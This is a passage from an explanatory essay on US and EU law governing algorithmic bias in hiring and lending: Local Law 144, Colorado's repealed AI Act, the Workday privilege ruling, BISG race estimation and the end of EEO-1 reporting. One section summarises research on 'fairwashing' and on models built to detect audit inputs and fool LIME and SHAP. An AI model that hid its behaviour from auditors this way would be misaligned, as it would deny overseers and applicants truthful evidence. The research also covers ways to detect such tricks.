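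The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Since then it has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment tools. But nobody appears to have reported a penalty under Local Law 144 by early December 2026.

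The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such systems elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. In these cases, human recruiters assess applicants instead of a model, and no auditor has to check the recruiters' decisions.

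### Explanations that make a model look fair

A company can also produce a misleading explanation of the model itself. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called this "fairwashing". They wrote software to search for simple, readable rules that matched most of an unfair model's decisions but appeared much fairer.

Suppose the supermarket's vendor looks for a readable rule based on experience and qualifications. It finds one that selects 348 of the 360 people the network chose from group A. From group B, the rule selects all 168 people the network chose and 48 whom the network rejected.

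| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Decisions that match the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 360 (30%) | 168 (21%) | 0.70 | |
| Readable rule | 348 (29%) | 216 (27%) | 0.93 | 97% |

The vendor could truthfully tell a judge that the rule reproduces 97% of the network's decisions. But in most of the remaining 3%, the network rejected someone from group B whom the rule would have selected.

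The vendor may end up with much the same rule without intending to, if it tries ten ways of explaining the network and shows the court the one that looks most sensible.

Explanation tools can be fooled in other ways. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues attacked LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for post-hoc explanation. Both tools test a model on altered applications, which often look unrealistic, such as one from a 20-year-old with 30 years' experience. The researchers built a model that decided about real people by race alone but ignored race when it detected an altered application. LIME then ranked an irrelevant input as the main reason for the decisions, while SHAP was somewhat harder to fool.

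Later research has found more ways to make explanations misleading, and some defences. In 2021 Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a fairwashed rule can also make decisions about new people look fair, and can do the same for other models. In 2023 Gabriel Laberge and colleagues manipulated SHAP by choosing which people it compares an applicant with.

However, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues found in 2022 that fairwashing can be detected, because a fairwashed rule matches the model much less well for some groups than for others. In the supermarket example, the rule matches the network for 99% of group A but only 94% of group B. Their detector still worked when the person doing the fairwashing knew about it.

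The simplest defence against fairwashing is to count the network's own decisions, since no explanation can change a ratio of 0.70. A worker who has proved a disparity under Title VII already has that figure. Fairwashing could still help an employer at the next step, where a sensible-looking rule could make the network seem job-related. It could also mislead someone who sees only the explanation of her own decision. If courts rewarded companies for explanations without checking them against outcomes, companies would have a reason to choose the most flattering one.

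### Colorado's presumption for paperwork

Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act would have directly given companies legal credit for producing documents. It would have required deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that had a risk-management programme, completed annual impact assessments, gave the required notices and met the act's other duties would have had a rebuttable presumption that it had taken this care. Developers would have had a similar presumption for meeting their own documentation duties. Only the state attorney general could have enforced the act.

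Suppose Harbour, the warehouse with the neural network, had reported in an assessment that it interviews 30% of women and 50% of men. The act required Harbour to describe any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps it had taken to reduce that risk. Harbour could have written that it would monitor the situation. The presumption depended mainly on completing the assessment, and a bad result would not automatically have removed the presumption.

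The act did impose one duty that depended on a system's results. A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. But the act defined discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so Harbour could have decided that its disparity was justified and reported nothing.

The presumption might have changed little in law, because the attorney general would normally have had to prove a lack of reasonable care anyway. It could have affected companies more, by giving compliance departments a list of documents to produce. Edelman's work suggests that courts might gradually have come to equate reasonable care with producing those documents.

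#### Repeal before it took effect

None of this happened. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026. The AI company xAI then sued to block it, and a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request, as LawFuel reports. The legislature passed a replacement 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, describe the change as a response to complaints from the federal government and industry.

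Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It also drops the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law also covers human review of decisions (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). It applies from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) treats that challenge as still pending. The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by January 1, 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*).

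Without the duty of care, a presumption of reasonable care has nothing to apply to. The 2024 act might have rewarded assessments that changed nothing, but it at least required companies to do them. A notice that a company used an automated tool doesn't show whether the tool is fair.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, treat paperwork more carefully. In a discrimination case about an automated tool, both evidence of anti-bias testing and the lack of it are relevant. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results and "the response to the results". Thorough testing would help an employer little if it did nothing about the results. These factors are almost the same as those that distinguish useful records from records made for show, although the regulations don't specify how much weight each should have.

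### What documents are good for

Even a document written for show preserves evidence. A business-justification memo lists the alternatives a lender rejected, so a claimant who obtained it would find it easier to prove that a less discriminatory model existed.

Published audits can be useful for the same reason, if someone keeps them. One New York employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, and researchers know about it only because others saved a copy. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the previous year's figures. They recommend that the enforcing agency keep a public archive and that employers preserve every past audit. A law requiring this would make even mediocre audits more useful, because a claimant could compare a tool's results from year to year.

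Documents also help the people inside a company who want a fairer model. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that whenever another lender settled a case, the fair-lending team used the settlement to argue that their company should do better. Others asked their colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing. A written policy gives such a team stronger support. An executive might reject a fairer model in a meeting but hesitate to sign a memo saying that she did so to avoid a tiny loss of accuracy.

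That works only if she thinks someone outside the company might read the memo. The same possibility gives her lawyers a reason to do the testing under legal privilege, or to advise against testing at all.

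## Avoiding measurement

Some companies deal with the risk of a discrimination claim by not finding out how their models treat different groups, or by keeping others from finding out. Northside, the warehouse with the points table, never recorded its applicants' sex, so it has nothing to compare. Another company may have the data but never run the comparison. A more careful one may run it under its lawyers' direction to keep the results secret. A vendor may sign contracts that leave applicants' records with its customers, out of reach of anyone who sues only the vendor.

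A rejected applicant can't easily tell these companies apart, because none of them gives her selection rates. But a company that has secretly tested its model can still fix it, while nobody at Northside will notice if its table excludes far more women than men.

### Why a test result can be dangerous

Suppose the supermarket chain tests its network and finds the selection-rate ratio of 0.70. A claimant who obtained that figure could use it to prove the disparity and to show that the chain knew about it. When Judge Lin dismissed the intent claims against Workday, she held that knowing about a disparity isn't the same as intending it. But a chain that saw the figure and did nothing would have trouble explaining that to a jury.

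Intentional discrimination could cost an employer more than disparate impact. If a claimant proves only disparate impact, Title VII limits the remedies to measures such as back pay and an order to hire. If a jury finds intentional discrimination, it can also award each claimant up to $300,000 in compensatory and punitive damages against the largest employers. The federal age discrimination statute doubles back pay if the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility.

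Acting on the result carries the opposite risk because of *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to 118 firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%), a ratio of 0.54. The ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

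In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters who sued. It held that discarding the exam results because of race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides the pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams weren't related to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

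This seems to trap a company that has both tested and validated its model. A stronger criterion study gives the supermarket chain less reason to expect to lose a disparate-impact case, and so a weaker justification for discarding the model's results. If the chain had never calculated the ratio, it couldn't be accused of acting on it.

#### Choosing a model with group outcomes in view

Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that *Ricci* does not stop a company from auditing a model and changing it for future applicants. In *Ricci*, New Haven discarded the results of an exam that firefighters had studied for and taken under announced rules. No applicant has earned a result under a model that a company hasn't used yet. The majority opinion supports Kim because it allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

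On this reading, the supermarket chain may train both of its networks, compare their selection rates, and use the one with the smaller gap. The chain then applies the same rules to everyone, and neither network needs to know an applicant's group. The chain may not run the first network and then move 24 people from group B onto the interview list because of their group. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. Switching networks during a hiring round, after applicants have their scores, would be much closer to what New Haven did.

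The objection is that a company choosing a model for its racial results is still making a decision because of race. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, told NPR in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) that an employer is in unlawful territory if workforce data motivates its decisions even in part. She was talking about hiring and promotion, but someone could extend the argument to choosing models.

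Courts have so far been more permissive. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld new race-blind admissions rules at a selective Virginia high school, although the school board had wanted a more diverse intake. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024, with two justices dissenting. That case was about the Constitution, and no court appears to have decided whether an employer may choose between two models for a similar reason. Kim's reading is better supported by the existing cases, but a cautious company may not want to pay for a lawsuit to settle the question.

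*Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, a 2021 paper by Alice Xiang of Sony AI, describes the resulting stalemate, in which most methods for reducing bias need data on protected characteristics but the law strongly prefers decisions that are blind to them. In 2019 HUD proposed to protect housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used no protected characteristics or close substitutes and predicted a valid outcome. This protection would have rewarded a company for leaving race out of its model whether or not the results were fair. HUD dropped it from the final rule.

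Xiang proposes that developers use race data to identify and cancel the effects of race on other inputs. They could defend this as preventing decisions made "because of" race, which is the wording of the statutes. She concedes that proving causation is difficult, particularly with methods designed to find correlations.

### The Workday discovery order

A company that wants to test for bias but fears the results can try to keep them confidential. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* asked for Workday's bias-testing results, the code and data used to produce them, and records of people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers.

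The dispute went to Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. In a scheduling order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Beeler, 2025), she gave the plaintiffs until May 30, 2025 to file a brief, but they apparently never did. They tried again in April 2026, and she ruled on May 29.

#### Tests that lawyers direct

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer secret if their purpose is legal advice. It protects what the client tells the lawyer, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The plaintiffs suing Workday argued that test results are facts, that code written by data scientists is engineering, and that the company's lawyers had been giving business advice.

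Beeler disagreed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had curated the data, that the tests were for legal advice, and that the company had not given the data to any regulator. This was "more than mere direction by its attorneys". According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, she found a 2004 Georgia case more relevant than *Upjohn*. In the Georgia case, the raw data behind a statistical analysis was not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to analyse it were, because they could reveal the lawyer's thinking.

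She rejected the objection that the tests were irrelevant and found that the data had some value as evidence of disparate impact, even if it wasn't the best evidence (Favro, *AI Governance*). The plaintiffs therefore lost access to information that could have helped them prove their case.

Under the ruling, a company benefits from letting lawyers choose the data, keeping the results from regulators, and restricting who sees them inside the company. The internal restriction may harm applicants the most. Workday limited access to people who needed the results to give legal advice, which might exclude an engineer who could retrain the model. Lawyers can tell engineers to change a model without showing them the analysis, but then the engineers may not know what to change, as in the fair-lending interviews.

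But without privilege, the company might not test at all, like the vendor in the earlier example that would have had to disclose every result. A ruling for the plaintiffs would have helped them but might have discouraged other vendors from testing. Which effect is larger depends on how often companies fix the problems they find in confidential tests, which outsiders can't observe.

#### Advertising tests without showing them

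A company can lose privilege by revealing the advice it wants to protect or by relying on it in court. The plaintiffs said Workday had lost privilege by publishing an "AI Fact Sheet" that mentioned its bias tests. They also pointed out that Workday had not kept its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and had shared 2023 test data on Spotlight, one of the challenged products, with an outside auditor.

Beeler held that "invoking the mere existence of its bias testing outside of litigation" did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results from people who sue. Customers learn little from this, because a vendor with bad results could truthfully say the same. But if Workday argued in court that its tests showed no bias in its products, it would probably have to produce the data, as Houston Harbaugh warns.

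A vendor can also commission a separate test for publication. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an outside firm's analysis of the A to D grades that Spotlight gave people applying to Workday itself. The firm, which completed the analysis in March 2026, examined six months of applications for jobs around New York City and reported no evidence of disparate impact. It looked only at the five job profiles with the most applications, and left out people who had not given their race or sex.

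Private results could help a less scrupulous vendor to decide what to test in public. Suppose it has ten job profiles, and its lawyers know that four of them have ratios below 0.8. If an auditor picked five at random, the chance of getting only good ones would be

(6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) ≈ 2.4%

If the vendor picks them using its secret results, the chance is 100%. Choosing the busiest profiles, as in Workday's analysis, leaves the vendor much less room to select favorable results. A judge or customer reading any public audit should ask who chose its scope and what they already knew.

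Tests run to comply with regulations are harder to keep secret. In a post on a hiring company's blog, *Why the May 29 Workday Ruling Should Change How HR Teams Pick*, Gafni (2026) reports that Workday did not claim privilege over a 2023 audit of Spotlight under New York City's law. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to separate these tests from the ones they run for legal advice, which would leave them with one set of results for the public and another for their lawyers.

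#### Records that belong to customers

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". The plaintiffs argued that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data because its standard contract lets it disclose the data when the law requires.

Beeler looked at the rest of the contract, which gives customers ownership of their content and lets them ask a court to stop Workday from disclosing it, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Workday therefore had no legal right to obtain the data on demand, so in her view it did not control the data. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday instead. She encouraged everyone to reach an agreement.

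Such contracts are reasonable, since neither employers nor most applicants would want a software vendor to hand out applicants' personal details. But they mean that a person who sues the vendor must collect the evidence from employers she hasn't sued. Workday says that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on a challenged feature. If a subpoena to each took $10,000 of a lawyer's time, reaching all of them would cost about $1.1 million, and an expert would then have to combine 112 sets of records.

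A defendant may later benefit from missing data. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday is now using the lack of ages in the plaintiffs' data against them. But records from Workday's customers might not have supplied the ages either, since many application forms don't ask for a date of birth.

This arrangement protects vendors better than employers. If the rejected supervisor sues the warehouse company, the company has to produce the applicant records it owns, but it may lack the evidence the vendor holds. Sharma (2026), in *What the Workday Case Reveals About AI Hiring Records*, advises buyers to specify in the contract who keeps which records, so that someone can connect an applicant to the model version, settings and score. CDF Labor Law likewise tells employers to negotiate access to scoring data and the results of any bias tests, though an employer worried only about being sued might prefer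 not to have either.

#### Workforce reports

The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's filings as a federal contractor and its own EEO-1 reports, the yearly counts of employees by race and sex that large companies had to file with the EEOC. Workday uses the same AI tools on its own applicants. The judge considered these documents relevant to whether Workday knew about possible disparities, both under the theory that it acted as its customers' agent and under the theory that it was liable as an employer itself. Judge Lin struck the employer theory on June 22, according to Maatman and colleagues, but the agency theory remains.

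The reports are a poor substitute for what the plaintiffs lost. They count Workday's employees, many of whom it hired before the challenged tools existed, and omit the people it rejected. If they show a disparity, Workday can attribute it to older hiring practices or the mix of people who applied. But under this holding, a report that a company files with the government could hurt the company, which gives companies another reason to welcome the end of reporting.

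#### Judge Lin's review

On June 12 the plaintiffs asked Lin to overturn the order, and she told Workday to respond on the question of control. On June 24 she left the order in place, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law", according to Houston Harbaugh, which seems to have published the only account of her review. A district judge reviewing this kind of order doesn't decide every point anew, so Lin might have ruled differently if she had decided the question first. The order doesn't bind other courts.

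Privilege also depends on facts that another company might not be able to prove. Law firms writing about the order mostly treat it as a set of instructions. Maatman and colleagues tell companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing, and CDF Labor Law recommends regular, well-documented tests, but neither advises companies to stop testing.

### When lenders may not ask

Lenders can have a better reason for lacking demographic data, because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask credit applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. Congress and regulators feared that loan officers who had the answers would use them to discriminate. The main exception is mortgages, for which lenders must ask about applicants' race and sex and report the answers. So a bank knows the race of many of its mortgage applicants, but must guess it when the same people apply for a credit card.

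The usual method of guessing is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines an applicant's surname with her address. With only two groups, the probability that she is Black is

(share of people with her surname who are Black × share of all Black people who live in her neighbourhood) ÷ (the same product for Black people + the same product for white people)

Suppose 40% of people with a woman's surname are Black and 60% are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 100,000 white people. The probability that she is Black is (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 73%. If she marries and takes a surname shared by 10% Black and 90% white people, the probability falls to (0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 31%, although her race hasn't changed.

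Lenders use these probabilities to compare groups, not to label individuals, but errors don't simply cancel out in a large group. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants who each have a 75% probability of being Black and 1,000 who each have a 25% probability, and these probabilities are accurate on average. The lender can count each applicant as partly Black and partly white, in proportion to the probability, or count everyone above 50% as Black.

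| What the lender's model really does | True approval gap (points) | Gap when weighting by probability | Gap when counting everyone above 50% as Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants in both sets | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Approves 40% of everybody in the first set and 60% in the second | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the first row, the true ratio of approval rates is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. Weighting by probability gives approval rates of 47.5% and 52.5%, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. In the second row, the cruder method doubles the true gap. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' race can't tell which row describes its model, so it can't know whether its estimate of the gap is too high or too low.

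Each side in a lawsuit can use this uncertainty. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department relied on estimates from names and addresses in a case against the car-finance company Ally, which paid $98 million to settle. The industry attacked the method for years. An estimate with known weaknesses is still much better than no estimate, particularly for comparing two candidate models on the same applicants, because many of the errors will be similar for both.

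#### A privilege with conditions

Congress gave lenders a privilege for self-tests in 1996, under both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. In a self-test, a lender might send testers of different races to ask about the same loan. The lender can keep the results from regulators and borrowers, as long as it takes appropriate corrective action when the results show that it probably broke the law. Regulation B also lets a lender ask applicants their race for a self-test, if it tells them they don't have to answer.

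The privilege covers only tests that create new information. Under Regulation B, a study of a lender's loan and application files doesn't qualify, because the lender could derive the results from records it already has. This excludes the most obvious test of a credit model, which is to run it on past applications and compare approval rates by estimated race. To keep such a study confidential, a lender has to rely on its lawyers, as Workday did.

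The 1996 privilege is better for borrowers than attorney-client privilege because it requires the lender to fix violations in return for secrecy. However, since the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in July 2026, the regulation may no longer treat an unjustified but unintended disparity in a lender's car loans as a violation. A lender that finds such a disparity might then be able to keep the 1996 privilege without correcting it.

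### The federal retreat from measurement

Unlike lenders, large American employers have long been required by the government to count their workers by race and sex. Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEO-1 report began in 1966 and covered companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose abolishing it. The proposal would also abolish five similar reports from unions, apprenticeship programmes, state and local governments, schools and colleges, as well as the related record-keeping rules.

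The EEOC based its proposal mainly on the Constitution. It argued that a federal rule requiring employers to classify workers by race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and that collecting data from every large employer, when most face no allegation, is not narrowly tailored. It also argued that the reports may encourage discrimination against people who are not considered minorities, because employers may try to improve their numbers before the agency investigates, and said that the burden on employers outweighs any small benefit.

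The December 8 vote to end the EEO-1 report was again 2–1. The dissenter, Kalpana Kotagal, said, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Lucas answers that the agency can still subpoena data from an employer under investigation. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that the reports helped the agency decide quickly which employers to look at. This is a real loss, because the power to subpoena doesn't help if the agency has no information that would make it suspect an employer. But the reports seldom proved discrimination alone, and they contained no selection rates, so they could not have shown whether a hiring model had a disparate impact.

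Lucas also told NPR that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know its employees' race and sex. The people who build or configure hiring models usually belong to neither group. If companies also applied her view to applicants, they would keep data on race and sex away from model builders, which is much the same separation that the Workday order rewards.

The EEOC's plan to repeal the record-keeping rules in the Uniform Guidelines may matter more for models, because those rules cover applicants and support the inference agencies can draw from missing records. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) notes that these rules and the EEO-1 report gave employers their legal basis for asking applicants and employees about race and sex. An employer that kept asking after both ended would need another reason, and might worry that a rejected white or male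 applicant would cite the question as evidence of bias. Some states have their own reporting requirements, and Seyfarth expects more to follow.

### Rules that reward or require testing

California's 2025 employment regulations make it harder to benefit from not knowing whether a system is biased, because they let a court consider a lack of anti-bias testing. Sharma adds that employers must keep data from automated decisions for at least four years, and that providers of the systems have a similar duty. He notes that an employer may still have no contractual right to get the records its vendor keeps.

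Under these regulations, an employer that wants credit for its tests has to show a judge the results and what it did about them, which would normally waive any privilege. If it keeps the tests secret, the claimant can argue that the court has no evidence of testing. A company operating in California therefore has a reason to run at least one test that it is willing to disclose, though it might have its lawyers run a confidential one first.

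Massachusetts has treated the failure to test models as wrong in itself. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also agreed to set up a system for testing its models, assessing their risks and reporting to her office.

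No judge decided whether the law required Earnest to test, so another lender could contest the theory. But the theory changes the incentives for a company that would rather not know whether its model has a disparate impact. A claimant without selection rates may be unable to begin an ordinary disparate-impact case, while an attorney general can demand documents before suing and ask for the company's tests. The settlement did not depend on anyone understanding the model, and Earnest could comply while using an opaque one.

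The European Union has instead tried to remove a legal obstacle to measurement. The GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data, which includes race, religion and health but not sex or age. A European employer can therefore usually compare outcomes by sex, but comparing them by ethnicity is much harder. Article 10 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. It also had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete the data once it had corrected the bias.

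The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, extends this permission to other AI systems and to the companies that deploy them, but still requires strict necessity. It removes one excuse for not testing but creates little pressure to test. Separate duties to examine training data for bias apply only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. A company can't use the permission if it has no sensitive data and its applicants refuse to supply any.

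### How much companies really avoid testing

The evidence that companies avoid measurement is weaker than the evidence that they have reasons to. Xiang states that fear of liability has led practitioners not to measure or reduce bias. She relies largely on a 2021 study by McKane Andrus and colleagues, who interviewed 38 people working on algorithmic fairness, and on earlier work by Miranda Bogen and colleagues. Bogen and colleagues found that companies, especially in heavily regulated industries, were unlikely to collect sensitive data for anti-discrimination work because they feared it would expose them to liability.

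People who work on fairness know a lot about why their employers refuse them data, but those interviewed were not a random sample and may not have seen the legal advice behind a refusal. The interviews also took place before most of the current lawsuits and before the federal government turned against disparate impact. The fear could well be greater now, but nobody appears to have repeated the studies.

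Surveys give better evidence that developers lack demographic data than of why they lack it. In a 2019 survey by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues, 70% of the practitioners asked said that tools for auditing fairness without individuals' demographics would be at least very useful. Many of the practitioners the team interviewed could collect this information only in aggregate, if at all. School policies and a federal privacy law prevented some who worked with schools from collecting pupils' race or sex. A company under such restrictions lacks the data whether or not it fears a lawsuit.

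However, some companies do test their models. The large lenders in the fair-lending interviews did so routinely because examiners asked to see the results. Workday also tests its products, and fought to keep the results private. This suggests that companies with good lawyers may be more likely to test in secret than to avoid testing, and that the companies that know least about their models may be smaller ones that bought them and never thought to ask about them.

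Nobody can confirm this from public information, because a company that keeps its test results secret looks the same as one that has none. Court rules partly remedy this, since a party that withholds documents as privileged normally has to describe them in a log for the other side. A claimant can then learn that a test exists and when the company ran it. If judges also required companies to disclose which version of a model they had tested and whether they changed it afterwards, researchers could begin to find out how often secret tests lead to better models.
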